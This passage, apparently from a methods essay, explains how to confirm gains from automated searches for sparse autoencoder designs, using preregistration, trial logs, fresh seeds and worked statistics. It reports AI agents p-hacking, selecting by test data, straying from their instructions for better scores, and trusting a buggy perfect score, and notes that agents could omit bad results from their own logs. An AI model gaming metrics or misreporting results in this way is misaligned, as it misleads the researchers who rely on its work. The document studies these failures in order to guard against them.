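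Gunsilius and colleagues found the same pattern in the agents they asked for a "compelling" finding. On data with no effect, the agents' p-values piled up near zero, whereas they would have spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the agents had picked their analyses without looking at the results. When the researchers ran the agents' programs unchanged on new data with no effect, only 4.1% to 5.9% of the results were significant. The programs were sound tests, and the false positives came from choosing them after seeing the results.

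Some automated research systems have this kind of selection built in. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, audited two open-source systems that run experiments and write papers about them. They gave each system five finished experiments, which ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores, and recorded which one it chose to develop further. Then they reversed the order of only the test scores. A system that ignored test data would have chosen as before. The AI Scientist v2 picked the experiment with the worst training and validation scores in 49% of trials, up from 0% before the reversal. Agent Laboratory picked it in 10%, up from 1%.

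### What the plan should contain

The plan should specify every choice that could change the test's conclusion. The table gives an example plan for an SAE design that scored best in a search on one layer of one language model.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Frozen code | One saved version of the design, its settings and the evaluation code, always using the last checkpoint |
| Primary metric | sae-probes at k = 5, averaged over the confirmation datasets |
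| Limit on side effects | Reconstruction error at most 2% above the baseline's |
| Baselines and their tuning | BatchTopK and Matryoshka, each tuned with as many trials as the new design had |
| Seeds | A fixed list for every design; a crashed run gets one rerun with the next seed on the list |
| Models | Two language models that the search never used, with the layers named |
| Smallest gain that matters | 0.005 |
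| Decision rule | The three verdicts described below |
| If the test fails | Publish the same results table, with the verdict in the abstract |

The plan names one primary metric because a worthless design with a 5% chance of passing each of eight independent metrics would pass at least one of them 34% of the time. The team can still report the other seven, but a design that fails the primary metric fails the test even if it passes others.

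The smallest gain that matters has to come from the intended use, before anyone knows what the test will show. It also gives the team a way to distinguish a negative result from an inconclusive one. Suppose the test produces a 90% confidence interval for the average gain over the better baseline. The rule could then be:

- If the whole interval lies below 0.005, the gain is too small to matter.
- If the interval lies above zero and reaches 0.005 or more, the design is an improvement.
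- If the interval includes both zero and 0.005, the test is inconclusive.

An interval from 0.002 to 0.011 would count as an improvement, and one from −0.003 to 0.004 would rule out a worthwhile gain. An interval from −0.002 to 0.010 would mean that the test was too small. (The next section covers how large it must be.)

People often omit the last row of the table. Without it, a team whose design fails can go back to searching, test the next winner and publish only the test that passes. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) gives a stricter example. Its plan set three pass marks and specified what the researchers would do if each one failed. All three failed, and each failure determined the design of the next stage. The rules also prohibited lowering a threshold or adding seeds after seeing data.

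Readers need a way to check that the plan came first. *Layer-Matched Sparse Attention for Low-Redundancy 3D Reconstruction* (2026), a computer-vision paper, prints part of a hash for each plan and the time the plan was fixed. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. However, the paper reports that the pass marks for its main evaluation were in a design document that had no hash of its own.

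A hash can show that a plan has not changed, but not when it was written. Dates in a team's own files do not prove this either, because the team can alter them. It is safer to post the plan, or at least its hash, on an independent registry that records the date.

### Pass marks in interpretability papers

A few interpretability papers have already set numerical pass marks in advance. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, studied a form of feature absorption in which an SAE represents a family of concepts, such as kinds of fruit, by one shared direction. They derived a formula for how strong the sparsity penalty must be before sharing becomes cheaper than giving each concept its own latent:

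λ = α²k / (k − 1)

Here k is the number of concepts present at once, and α measures how much each concept differs from the family's common direction. Families with a higher threshold should show less absorption. Under the plan, a correlation between threshold and absorption of −0.6 or below would pass, and one above −0.3 would falsify the prediction.

Across 50 families in an SAE for Pythia-160M, the correlation was +0.41. Zhang and colleagues traced the wrong sign to family size, which distorted their measure of absorption. They developed new measures on the same families, froze the whole procedure, and then applied it to families they had not examined. The correlations on the new families were −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11, slightly weaker than the −0.681 and −0.933 on the development families.

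The plan kept the original failure on the record, and the second test is much better evidence than the development results alone. But that test supports a revised measure on one language model and one set of SAEs, not the prediction registered first. The paper reports the failure in its limitations section but mentions only the later success in its abstract.

A test also provides no evidence if nothing can fail it. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) set four numerical thresholds for a complete explanation of a small transformer that checks sequences of brackets. The explanation was a simplified copy of the trained network, so it met three of the thresholds automatically, as McCann acknowledges. The fourth compared the network's outputs with the correct answers, and the result was 1.74 times the limit. When McCann applied the other three thresholds to separately trained networks, where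 failure was possible, none was met. Before registering a test, a team should run it on a broken SAE and on retrained copies of the baseline. A null search can show how often the whole procedure passes a worthless winner.

Most papers will contain both planned and unplanned analyses, and readers should be able to tell them apart. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) labels every analysis in a table. "Pre-registered" means the authors fixed the thresholds before the run. Other labels mark pilots, exploratory work, and later analyses for which the authors wrote down how to interpret the result before seeing it. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) adds the outcomes to the original plan, leaves the plan's rules unedited, and lists each departure from the plan.

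### When the models and benchmarks are already public

Ordinary preregistration relies on the data not existing yet. That is rarely true in interpretability, where anyone can download Gemma-2-2B and run a public benchmark on it in an afternoon. A team could run its final test privately, see that it passes, and then register a plan for it. Such a plan would not protect against false discovery, even though its date would be genuine.

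Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose testing on a model that nobody has released yet. They address research that uses language models to label data, where people can reword a prompt until the labels support their claim. Researchers would use current models to settle their procedure, then register it with a description of which future models are eligible, precise enough for an outsider to decide whether any new model qualifies. They would then run the test on the first eligible release.

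The researchers tried the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, and presumably none were. In the other, models compared food diaries from two consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The later day had fewer about half the time. The researchers ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 language models and counted a combination as a "hack" if it made the false claim look true. They then checked whether each hack still worked on the next model released.

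| Task | What counted as a hack | Hacks found | Hacks that failed on the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | At least 3% labelled as AI-generated | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries | Later day judged lower at least 53% of the time | 44 | 32 (73%) |

Thomas and colleagues followed their own advice by registering the study in March 2026 and running it on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model released afterwards. Six of seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed. The protocol did not make real effects harder to detect. When the researchers created true differences of known size in the food diaries, measuring with the next model detected them about as often as repeating the measurement with the same model.

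About a quarter of the hacks carried over, but a lenient threshold may explain much of this for the diaries. With 100 pairs of days, random guessing would score 53% or higher about 31% of the time, close to the 27% of hacks that survived. Testing on a new model removes the advantage of having tuned to the old one, but the plan still needs a decision rule that chance results would rarely pass.

An SAE team could adapt the proposal by registering a test on the next open-weight language model from a list of developers, within a set size range. The weights must be downloadable because SAEs need the model's activations. In the original study, a researcher who registered on a random day would have waited 14.5 days on average for the next model, but that figure is for commercial models from four companies. A new model may also closely resemble its predecessor. When the researchers looked at each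 company's models separately, a smaller share of hacks failed for some companies, though always at least half.

Seeds have the same weakness as public models. A team could train with fifty seeds in private and register the five that worked best. The team can rule this out by deriving the seeds from a number that does not exist yet, such as the result of a lottery draw scheduled for after it publishes the plan.

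### A log of every trial

Readers also need a record of the search that found the winner, which a plan for the final test does not include. They need the number of trials to correct a search score, and the losing scores to estimate how much of the spread between candidates is noise. If an agent runs the search, this record can be produced automatically.

Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, describes a simple way to organise it, adapted from Andrej Karpathy's program for automated research. The search uses four files:

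| File | What it does in Shin's protocol | What it could be in an SAE search |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | States the goal, the rules and the number of experiments allowed | The task description given to the agent |
| Editable script | Holds the method, and is the only code the agent may change | The SAE's architecture and loss |
| Fixed evaluator | Runs the script on the search data and returns one score | The metric, data and training budget |
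| Log | Lists every attempt, its score and whether the agent kept it, discarded it or saw it crash | The same |

The agent edits the script, runs the evaluator, keeps the change if the score improves and adds a row to the log. Software can detect any edit to another file and treat that attempt as failed. After the search, the researcher scores the winning script once on a holdout that was never in the agent's workspace. Shin compares this to a pre-analysis plan because the design of the search stays fixed while the agent is free to edit the script.

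Shin tested the protocol on the task of combining 23 experts' forecasts of economic growth in the euro area into one forecast. Three separate searches ran 661 experiments in total. In the table, a value below 1 means the error was smaller than that of the plain average of the experts' forecasts.

| Search | Experiments | Relative error on search data | Relative error on holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
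| Run 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 |
| Run 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 |
| Run 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 |

Every apparent gain shrank on the holdout, and the third method, which had looked better than the first on the search data, showed a loss. The holdout covered only 36 quarters, and neither of the two remaining gains was statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.13), so the evidence that those methods work is still weak.

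The log also recorded how the agents strayed from their task. They were instructed to find a better way to set two parameters of an existing method, without combining it with others, but were also encouraged to try "more radical approaches" if progress stalled. The second search ended with a different method, which ranked the forecasters and corrected for recent bias. That method did best on the holdout, so the departure was useful, but nobody could have detected the departure from the final score alone.

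Shin notes several limits. The language model may remember economic events from the holdout period. The protocol does not replace formal corrections for selection, and an agent can depart from its written instructions to get a better score in ways that are hard to see. All three searches also exceeded their budget of roughly 200 experiments.

In this protocol the agent writes the log, although Shin saves the code of each attempt so that others can recompute the scores. It would be safer for the evaluator to write each row before returning the score, since an agent could then not omit a bad result. For an SAE search, each row should record:

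- the code version and the candidate it came from
- the training and evaluation seeds, the data and the checkpoint
- every metric computed, not just the one the agent was maximising
- the outcome, including crashes and runs stopped early
- the agent's reason for trying the change and its interpretation of the result

The log should also include human decisions, such as edits to the instructions, and every time someone looked at the holdout. Recording failures helps with the search itself and helps people who read the results. Claude once rejected an SAE idea after a bug had prevented it from testing the idea. A log that includes the code makes it possible to find such mistakes and try again.

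Luo and colleagues tested how much logs help an outside auditor. They asked a language model to decide whether automated research projects contained any of four flaws, including selective reporting of good test results. Half of the projects had the flaw, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The auditor was right 51% of the time with only the finished paper and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. With this extra material, it caught 67% of the selective reporting cases, up from 32%, but wrongly flagged about a quarter of the sound projects. Publishing a log makes selection easier to find, but someone still has to examine the log carefully.

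### What a plan costs

The usual objection is that fixing a plan in advance slows exploration, and that the best ideas come from following up surprises. Gunsilius and colleagues argue similarly that specifying the whole analysis in advance would prevent the problem but also remove the flexibility that makes coding agents useful.

The objection is a good reason not to preregister a search, but it is much weaker against a plan for the confirming test, which the team writes after exploration has produced a winner. The team can still follow up surprises. If the new SAE fails on sae-probes but does unexpectedly well on RAVEL, the team can report that as an exploratory finding and register a new test of it on fresh data.

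Correcting for selection afterwards can also miss more real effects than planning the test in advance. In one simulation by Gunsilius and colleagues, the employment programme had a real effect. A test planned in advance detected it in 79% of datasets, while their correction for the agent's selection detected an effect in 50%. The planned test had an advantage because the right outcome was specified beforehand. A fairer comparison is with the agents' own programs run unchanged on new data, as in a confirming test, which found an effect 68% of the time. Gaining that extra power requires a second dataset, which is easier to get for an SAE than for an employment programme.

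If a plan contains a mistake, such as a metric that crashes on the new model, the team can fix it with a dated amendment as long as nobody has seen the confirmation results. Zhang and colleagues made four amendments, including one that replaced Gemma-2-2B with Pythia-160M because Gemma required them to accept a licence. Once someone has seen the results, a changed test is exploratory, and the team needs new data to confirm the design.

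## Testing the winner on fresh seeds, data and models

Once the team has a plan, it can run its confirming test. The conclusions it can draw depend on which parts of the test were not used in the search and on how many SAEs the team can train.

### What each fresh test catches

| What is new | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Evaluation seeds | The score was lucky, for example in which latents the metric sampled |
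| Training seeds | One training run happened to go well |
| Datasets and concepts | The design suits only the few datasets in the search |
| Layer or language model | The design suits only one set of activations |
| Implementation | The gain comes from a detail of the code that the description leaves out |
| Practical task | The score rises but the tool is no more useful |

Tests further down the table are generally stronger because each usually includes the changes made in several of the rows above it. For example, testing on a new language model requires training a new SAE, which also means using a new training seed. But if the design fails one of these tests, the team can't tell which change was responsible, so it makes sense to start with the tests that take little compute and stop if the gain disappears.

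A gain that looks consistent on one benchmark can shrink on new datasets. The design introduced in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) beat the available baselines on SAEBench's sparse probing at both layers and both sparsity levels tested, but it was only marginally better on the 113 datasets of sae-probes. The two benchmarks also train their classifiers differently, so the datasets may not fully explain the smaller gain.

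Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations of the same prompts, its AUROC was 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5, because it responded to the English words and not to the idea. New examples from the original English dataset would not have caught this error.

A claim about language models in general needs to be tested on several models. A design that is no better than the baseline has an even chance of beating it on any one new model, so it will win on all of three models one time in eight, and on all of five one time in 32.

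### How many SAEs a confirming test needs

Suppose the score varies between runs with standard deviation s and the team wants to detect a true gain of g. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the number of SAEs to train for each design is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s²/g² ≈ 15.7 × (s/g)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Training one SAE on 300 million tokens took Chanin about three hours on an H100. The training figures in the table assume that rate and cover both the new design and the baseline.

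| Spread between runs (s) | SAEs per design, gain of 0.01 | GPU-hours | SAEs per design, gain of 0.005 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 3 | 18 | 10 | 60 |
| 0.008 | 10 | 60 | 40 | 240 |
| 0.016 | 40 | 240 | 160 | 960 |

The team should add one or two SAEs per design, because it has to estimate s from the same runs. If s is 0.008 from scoring alone and training seeds double it to 0.016, detecting a gain of 0.01 takes 240 GPU-hours instead of 60. Scoring 20 SAEs on sae-probes adds only two to five hours once the activations are saved.

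Longer training takes proportionally more compute. Chanin's SAEs trained on 1.5 billion tokens took about 12 hours each, so training ten for each of two designs would take 240 hours. Chanin used a single seed for each because repeating the runs would have taken too much compute. A team can do the main test with short training runs, but it should also check at least a few long ones, since a design that learns faster may not end up better.

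The choice of metric can change the number of SAEs needed even more than the length of training does. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports the spread over five training seeds for SAEs trained on 50 million tokens. For one design, the spread was 0.002 on sae-probes at k = 5 and 0.009 on RAVEL disentangle. At those spreads, detecting a gain of 0.01 on RAVEL takes about 13 SAEs per design, while three are enough to detect a gain of 0.005 on sae-probes. If the spread were 0.026, detecting a gain of 0.01 would take 106 SAEs per design.

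Chanin measured RAVEL's reseed noise at 0.001 on a fixed SAE, about a ninth of the spread between training seeds. A team that calculates its sample size from reseed noise alone could run a test that is far too small.

Using the winner's search score as g leads to the same mistake. In the earlier example of a hundred candidates, the winner appeared to lead by 0.022, but its true gain was 0.0045. With s at 0.008, the formula gives two SAEs per design to detect a gain of 0.022 and 50 to detect 0.0045. A test with two SAEs per design would detect the true gain less than one time in ten, so the team might discard a real improvement. It is safer to set g to the smallest gain that matters, which is already in the plan.

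If a team already has many baseline scores from identical code and settings, it needs only about half as many SAEs of the new design as the table gives. If k finalists share one baseline, it is most efficient to train about √k times as many copies of the baseline as of each finalist. With four finalists, that means twice as many.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Most teams cannot train ten copies of every candidate, so they have to divide their training runs between new ideas and repeats. Suppose the search is limited to 100 runs. As in the earlier example, true gains vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.004, and the noise in a single run is 0.008.

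| How the team uses 100 runs | Average true gain of the chosen design |
|---|---|
| 100 candidates once each | 0.0045 |
| 25 candidates four times each | 0.0056 |
| 60 candidates once each, then 40 more runs of the top scorer | 0.0041 |
| 60 candidates once each, then four more runs of each of the top ten | 0.0065 |

In the last row, the team picks the design with the best average over its five runs. Rerunning only the top scorer gives the worst result, because the extra runs measure that design precisely but don't let the team switch to a better one. A truly good design often misses first place after one noisy run but still makes the top ten.

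Having a shortlist matters more than the exact split. With 80 candidates and four more runs of each of the top five, the chosen design is worth about 0.0063.

Choosing from a shortlist is another round of selection, so the reruns used to choose the winner cannot also confirm it. Detecting a true gain of 0.0065 takes about 24 new SAEs per design, or 48 for two designs. A team planning a search of 100 runs should therefore set aside about 50 more before it starts.

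### Writing the code again

Most papers claim that an idea works, such as a new sparsity penalty, but their evidence comes from one program. Another programmer given the same description would make different choices wherever it is vague. *The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these choices matter. Agents wrote programs for tabular classification tasks, using ideas such as stopping training early or filtering the input features. The study included 3,048 attempts on 31 tasks across three rounds.

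In the last round, agents wrote five programs for each of four ideas on 18 tasks. The researchers picked the idea with the best average on development data and kept its best program. They then compared that program with twelve new programs for the same idea, using data they had not used for selection. The table shows the average gain over the baseline in accuracy points. One group of agents could make only four model calls per program, while the other worked in a longer coding session.

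| | Four-call agents | Longer sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen program, development data | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Chosen program, final data | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| New programs for the same idea, final data | 0.1 | 0.35 |

The first drop is what the winner's curse would produce, although the final programs also had more training data. The second drop occurred because the chosen program really was better than its replacements, for reasons that the description of the idea did not include. Among programs for the same idea, those that did better on one set of data tended to do better on the other too, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.68. Some replacements also failed to run, which counted as a large loss.

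The evidence for a general effect is weaker than the averages suggest. A few tasks accounted for most of the average gap between the chosen and new programs, and the median gap was only about 0.03 points. Among programs that a language model judged faithful to the idea, the gap for longer sessions was 0.33 points, but it fell to 0.01 without one task. The researchers also ran four main tests of whether different ways of combining several programs' scores led to better choices, and found no clear difference.

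A team that claims its idea improves SAEs should give a description of the idea, without the code, to another researcher or a fresh agent, and test the SAE they build from it. Bertran, Roth and Wu's reproducers similarly worked from descriptions of 64 tokens or fewer. A team that only wants to use its winning SAE can keep the code and skip this test.

Ning and colleagues also calculate when it is worth training each new program from a second seed. If the aim is to measure the idea as precisely as possible for a given cost, a second seed is better than more programs when

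cost of a program / cost of a seed > 2 × variance between programs / variance between seeds

In their experiment, one seed per program was best, because most programs had the same accuracy on all three seeds. SAE training results vary more between seeds, but each run also uses more resources. If writing a program takes half the resources of one training run, a second seed is worthwhile only when the variance between seeds is more than four times the variance between programs.

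The study gives some support to shortlists. For agents in longer sessions, judging each of the four ideas by one program led to choices that averaged 0.41 points below the best idea. Writing four more programs for each of the top two ideas reduced the shortfall to 0.32, and doing so for all four reduced it to 0.27. The shortlist achieved about two thirds of the improvement with half the extra programs. For the four-call agents, extra programs for all four ideas did not help on average. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the results, and its margins of error are wide.

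### Agents' winners on untouched data

In *Auto Research for Materials*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) built a final test into their search for better ways to predict material properties such as stiffness. Agents made 701 attempts across seven searches. Each search could change only one part of the method: the input features, the model, the input encoding or the training data. The agents saw average scores over five splits of the search data. After the searches ended, the researchers froze the best program from each one and scored it once on data held out from the search.

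Among these programs, the one with the best search score was also the best on the holdout for nine of ten properties. Random matching would give about 2.3 out of ten. The exception was a property with only 128 holdout examples, where the chosen program reduced the error in the search but did slightly worse than the baseline on the holdout. One program for encoding crystal structures had an average gain of 1.4% in the search and a 3.0% loss on the holdout.

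This is good evidence that the searches found real improvements, but the test was fairly easy. The holdout compared only three or four finalists and the baseline, not 701 attempts, and many of the gains were large. The best features reduced the error on one property by 48%. The count of nine out of ten also measures only whether the ranking held up, not whether the gains kept their size.

The researchers then combined the best features with the best model for crystal structures, and the average gain rose from 19.0% to 26.3%. They chose this combination after seeing the holdout results and scored it on the same holdout, so the result needs a new test, even though the agents did no further tuning.

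Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the August 2026 study of agents that fix alignment failures, separated four kinds of test:

- The agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks per failure.
- The researchers used a hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods.
- Three tests of general ability ruled out methods that damaged the model.
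- Petri, an audit in which another language model invents new scenarios, served as the final test.

They call the hidden benchmark a validation set because it influenced which methods they chose, and acknowledge that the best score among about 150 methods is inflated. The chosen methods still made the models safer than the untrained versions in almost every audit.

The separate tests also showed that gains on one benchmark can fail to carry over to others. When agents optimised only one benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the data a model processes), the winner closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it widened the gap by 11.9% and closed it by 2.0%. Three more teams each optimised one jailbreak benchmark, and their winners' average change on the other benchmarks was close to zero. Fresh seeds on each original benchmark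 would probably have confirmed the gains, because the models had improved at that one test.

Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard for two failures. The audit gives a score from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

| Method audited | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
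| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the benefit came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. Methods in the top half may have differed mostly by luck, or they may have fitted the benchmarks more closely without making the model safer. Four methods per failure are too few to distinguish these explanations or rule out slow progress. This is another reason to audit a shortlist and not just the winner.

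The tests of general ability show how harm can go undetected in a small sample. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a method could lose roughly 11 to 13 points and still pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, yet every method passed. A drop in all ten would be unlikely by chance, even though some of the methods share an untrained baseline. An SAE team that sets a limit on side effects should therefore require the whole confidence interval to stay within that limit, instead of accepting any drop that is not statistically significant.

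### Practical tasks and simple baselines

A design can improve a proxy metric across new seeds, datasets and models and still have no practical value if that metric has little to do with usefulness. The last test should therefore be a task that someone wants done, and it should compare the design with the simplest method that could do the task, because comparing two SAEs can show that one is better but not that either is worth using.

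In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE latents as inputs to probes on 113 datasets and compared these probes with ordinary methods on the raw activations. They expected SAEs to help most when data was scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or different from the training data, but logistic regression did better on average in all four situations.

Adding SAE probes to the other methods did not consistently improve performance. Under normal conditions, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

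The apparent advantage of SAE probes depended on the strength of the baseline. When both kinds of probe read only the last token of a text, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. SAE probes that could use every token won on 19.6% of the 60 datasets in that comparison. Giving the ordinary probes a good way to use every token reduced the SAE probes' win rate to 8.7%. A paper that had improved only the SAE probes could have reported a ninefold increase in their win rate.

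The same study compared eight SAE architectures published over about 14 months. Newer ones did slightly better as inputs to probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. Gains on the usual metrics had therefore not clearly made SAEs more useful for probing. The architectures may still have improved, since the scores varied a lot and probing is only one use of an SAE.

Steering, which changes a model's behaviour by editing its activations, had similar results. Chanin's review of earlier work describes AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on which SAE steering did worse than both prompting the model and adding the difference between the average activations of two groups of texts. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for SAEs on a safety-related probing task that year and gave SAE research a lower priority.

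Later work has mostly confirmed these weaknesses but limited what can be concluded from them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that supervised probes also beat SAEs on synthetic data, so noise in language-model benchmarks could not fully explain the gap. Claude's search has since closed that gap, but only on the synthetic model. Lamsiyah and colleagues described a 2026 test of steering a model to answer in a chosen language, in which a direction taken from ordinary activations scored 84.5 and one taken from SAE latents scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the difference.

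Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a supervised probe when the target is known, and with ordinary activation directions for controlling a model's output. They think SAEs are more promising for discovering things researchers did not know to look for, or for reusing one set of features across many questions.

The test should still include a simple baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE latents to discover that the AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. They later found that an ordinary probe could reveal the same flaw. A team could test discovery more directly by planting flaws in several datasets and comparing how many of them people find with the new SAE, the old SAE and an ordinary probe.

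### When a gain does not transfer

A gain that disappears on a new model may have been false from the start, or it may be real but limited to the original model. Retraining both designs from fresh seeds in the original setting helps show which is true.

| Original setting, fresh seeds | New setting | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gain remains | Gain remains | The improvement is real and carries over |
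| Gain remains | No gain | The improvement is real but limited |
| No gain | No gain | The original gain was luck, or too small to detect |
| No gain | Gain appears | One of the results is probably chance |

This check cannot detect overfitting to the original datasets, which would persist with any number of new seeds. To detect it, the team needs to test the method on new datasets with the original model.

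The team also can't conclude that a design gives no gain on a model just because the result there was not significant. A design might gain 0.010 on one model and 0.006 on another, and pass the significance test only on the first. To show that the gain differs between models, the team has to compare the two gains directly. With s at 0.008, detecting a difference of 0.01 between them takes about 20 SAEs for each design on each model, or 80 SAEs and 240 GPU-hours in total. This is four times the compute needed to detect a gain of 0.01 on one model.

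Poor settings can also make a good design fail. This may have happened to Claude's LISTA encoder on language models and to the weak-to-strong method on Claude Sonnet 4. In a fair transfer test, the team can therefore retune both the new design and the baseline, using the same number of trials for each, on data that the final comparison does not use.

If the gain holds up only in the original setting, the team can still publish it as a result about that setting. A design that reliably improves SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is useful to people who study that layer, and comparing Gemma-2-2B with a model where the design fails may reveal why it works.

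## Auditing a search of 300 candidates, worked through with numbers

In this invented example, a team uses an AI agent to look for a better SAE design for one language model. The agent trains and scores each of 300 candidates once, then reports that the best one beats the baseline by 0.031. The team has trained the baseline many times, and its scores have a standard deviation of 0.010 across runs. Before the search, the team set 0.005 as the smallest gain worth having.

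### Step 1: Compare the lead with luck

If none of the candidates is better than the baseline, the best should still lead by m(300) × 0.010 on average. Pav (2026), in *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, uses an approximation for m(K) that works in any spreadsheet:

m(K) ≈ 0.423 × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/K) + 0.577 × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(eK))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and e is 2.718. For 300 candidates the formula gives 2.9, or a lead of 0.029. A worthless candidate has about one chance in a thousand of leading by 0.031 or more, but the chance that at least one of 300 such candidates does so is 25%. The announcement is therefore very weak evidence of an improvement.

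The agent's log is more informative. Suppose the 300 scores average the same as the baseline and have a standard deviation of 0.0112, slightly more than the noise. If all the candidates were equally good and equally noisy, a spread that large would occur about once in 500 searches, so some of them probably do differ. The James–Stein estimator, a form of shrinkage, uses this spread to estimate how much of the winner's lead is real:

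share kept = 1 − (K − 2)s² / (sum of squared deviations from the average score)

The share is 0.2, so the winner's true value is probably about 0.006. Pav compared several such estimators on simulated trading strategies, and this one did best across many realistic settings.

### Step 2: Retrain the top ten

The team trains each of the top ten candidates from six fresh seeds and the baseline from twelve. Each finalist's average lead then has a standard error of

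0.010 × √(1/6 + 1/12) = 0.005

On the fresh seeds, the announced winner leads by only 0.006, which is consistent with the log. The candidate that ranked fourth in the search, with a lead of 0.026, still leads by 0.014. That is 2.8 standard errors, for a one-sided p-value of 0.0026, or 0.026 after multiplying by ten for the ten finalists. The team doesn't multiply by 300 because it did not use the fresh seeds to choose the finalists.

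The figure of 0.014 is still the best of ten, so it is probably too high. The log implies that true gains vary with a standard deviation of about 0.005. The team can combine this with the candidate's two scores, weighting each by its precision:

(0.026/0.010² + 0.014/0.005²) / (1/0.010² + 1/0.005² + 1/0.005²) = 0.009

The last term in the denominator shrinks the estimate towards zero, which is the average gain in the search, so the team should expect a gain of about 0.009 in the next test. If the team had retrained only the announced winner, it would have missed this candidate.

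### Step 3: Test on new models and concepts

The team freezes the fourth-ranked design and publishes its plan. It then trains six copies of the design and six of the baseline on each of two new language models, and scores them on concepts that were not used in the search. The average gain over the baseline is 0.009, with a standard error of 0.004.

There is probably a small gain, less than a third of the one announced, and in a different candidate. The 90% confidence interval runs from 0.002 to 0.016, which counts as an improvement under the decision rule described earlier, but the true gain could still be below 0.005.

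The standard error includes only the noise between runs. If the gain also varies between language models with a standard deviation of 0.005, the interval for models in general extends to zero. Two models are too few to measure that variation.

Steps 2 and 3 took 96 training runs, about a third as many as the search.

### How the verdict depends on the assumptions

Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the measured gains the same.

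| Assumption | Best of 300 by luck | Corrected p-value in step 2 | Standard error in step 3 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 0.029 | 0.026 | 0.004 | Probable small gain |
| Candidates' errors in the search have a correlation of 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.026 | 0.004 | Probable small gain |
| The fourth-ranked design's runs vary by 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.53 | 0.0065 | Inconclusive |
| The metric does not track quality | 0.029 | 0.026 | 0.004 | No evidence of a better SAE |

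If the agent trained all the candidates from the same seed, for example, their errors might be correlated. The chance of a lead of at least 0.031 would then fall from 25% to 8%. That would make the announced lead more impressive, but it wouldn't change the results of steps 2 and 3, which used fresh seeds.

The reduction can be large in practice. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) audited their own program for choosing machine-learning models automatically. Picking the candidate with the best test score inflated accuracy by at most 0.27 points, about a fifth of what the √(2 ln K) shortcut predicted, because all the candidates shared the same test examples.

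Using an "effective" number of trials to correct for correlation is risky. In *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, Nikolopoulos (2026) calculates this number by dividing the square of the number of candidates by the sum of all the squared correlations, including each candidate's correlation of 1 with itself. For 300 candidates with correlations of 0.5, the result is about four. Four independent candidates would produce an average lead of only 0.010 by luck, half the correct figure. Nikolopoulos uses the formula to describe how inflation grows in searches with many separate families of candidates, and does not claim that it works for every pattern of correlation.

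If the team doesn't know the correlations, it can use the method in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024), which gives a valid confidence interval for the winner however the errors are related. The interval is narrower when the winner is far ahead of the other candidates, but here the scores are too close together for that. The 95% interval runs from about −0.007 to 0.069.

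The fourth-ranked design may vary more across training seeds than the baseline. If its runs vary by 0.020, the lead of 0.014 is only 1.6 standard errors, and the final interval is −0.002 to 0.020. The team would need about 31 runs of each design, instead of 12, to bring the standard error back to 0.004.

If every candidate were this noisy, the team could tell from the log, because the best of 300 would lead by about 0.058. But the team cannot identify a single unstable design from the log, and unstable designs are more likely to reach the top ten. The team should therefore check the spread of each finalist's six runs. Six runs give only a rough estimate, but it is usually good enough to show that the noise has doubled.

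The team could get the same p-values with an invalid metric, such as TPP at N = 10, and learn nothing about whether the SAE had improved. More seeds would not help. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes an agent whose code compared text labels with numerical ones. As a result, the scoring function returned a perfect score, an error of 0.0, for any predictions, and would have done so on every rerun. The search treated this program as its best candidate.

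Controls can expose some invalid metrics. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap et al., 2026) found that SAEs trained on randomised language models got similar autointerp and reconstruction scores to SAEs trained on real models. It recommends routine use of randomised baselines.

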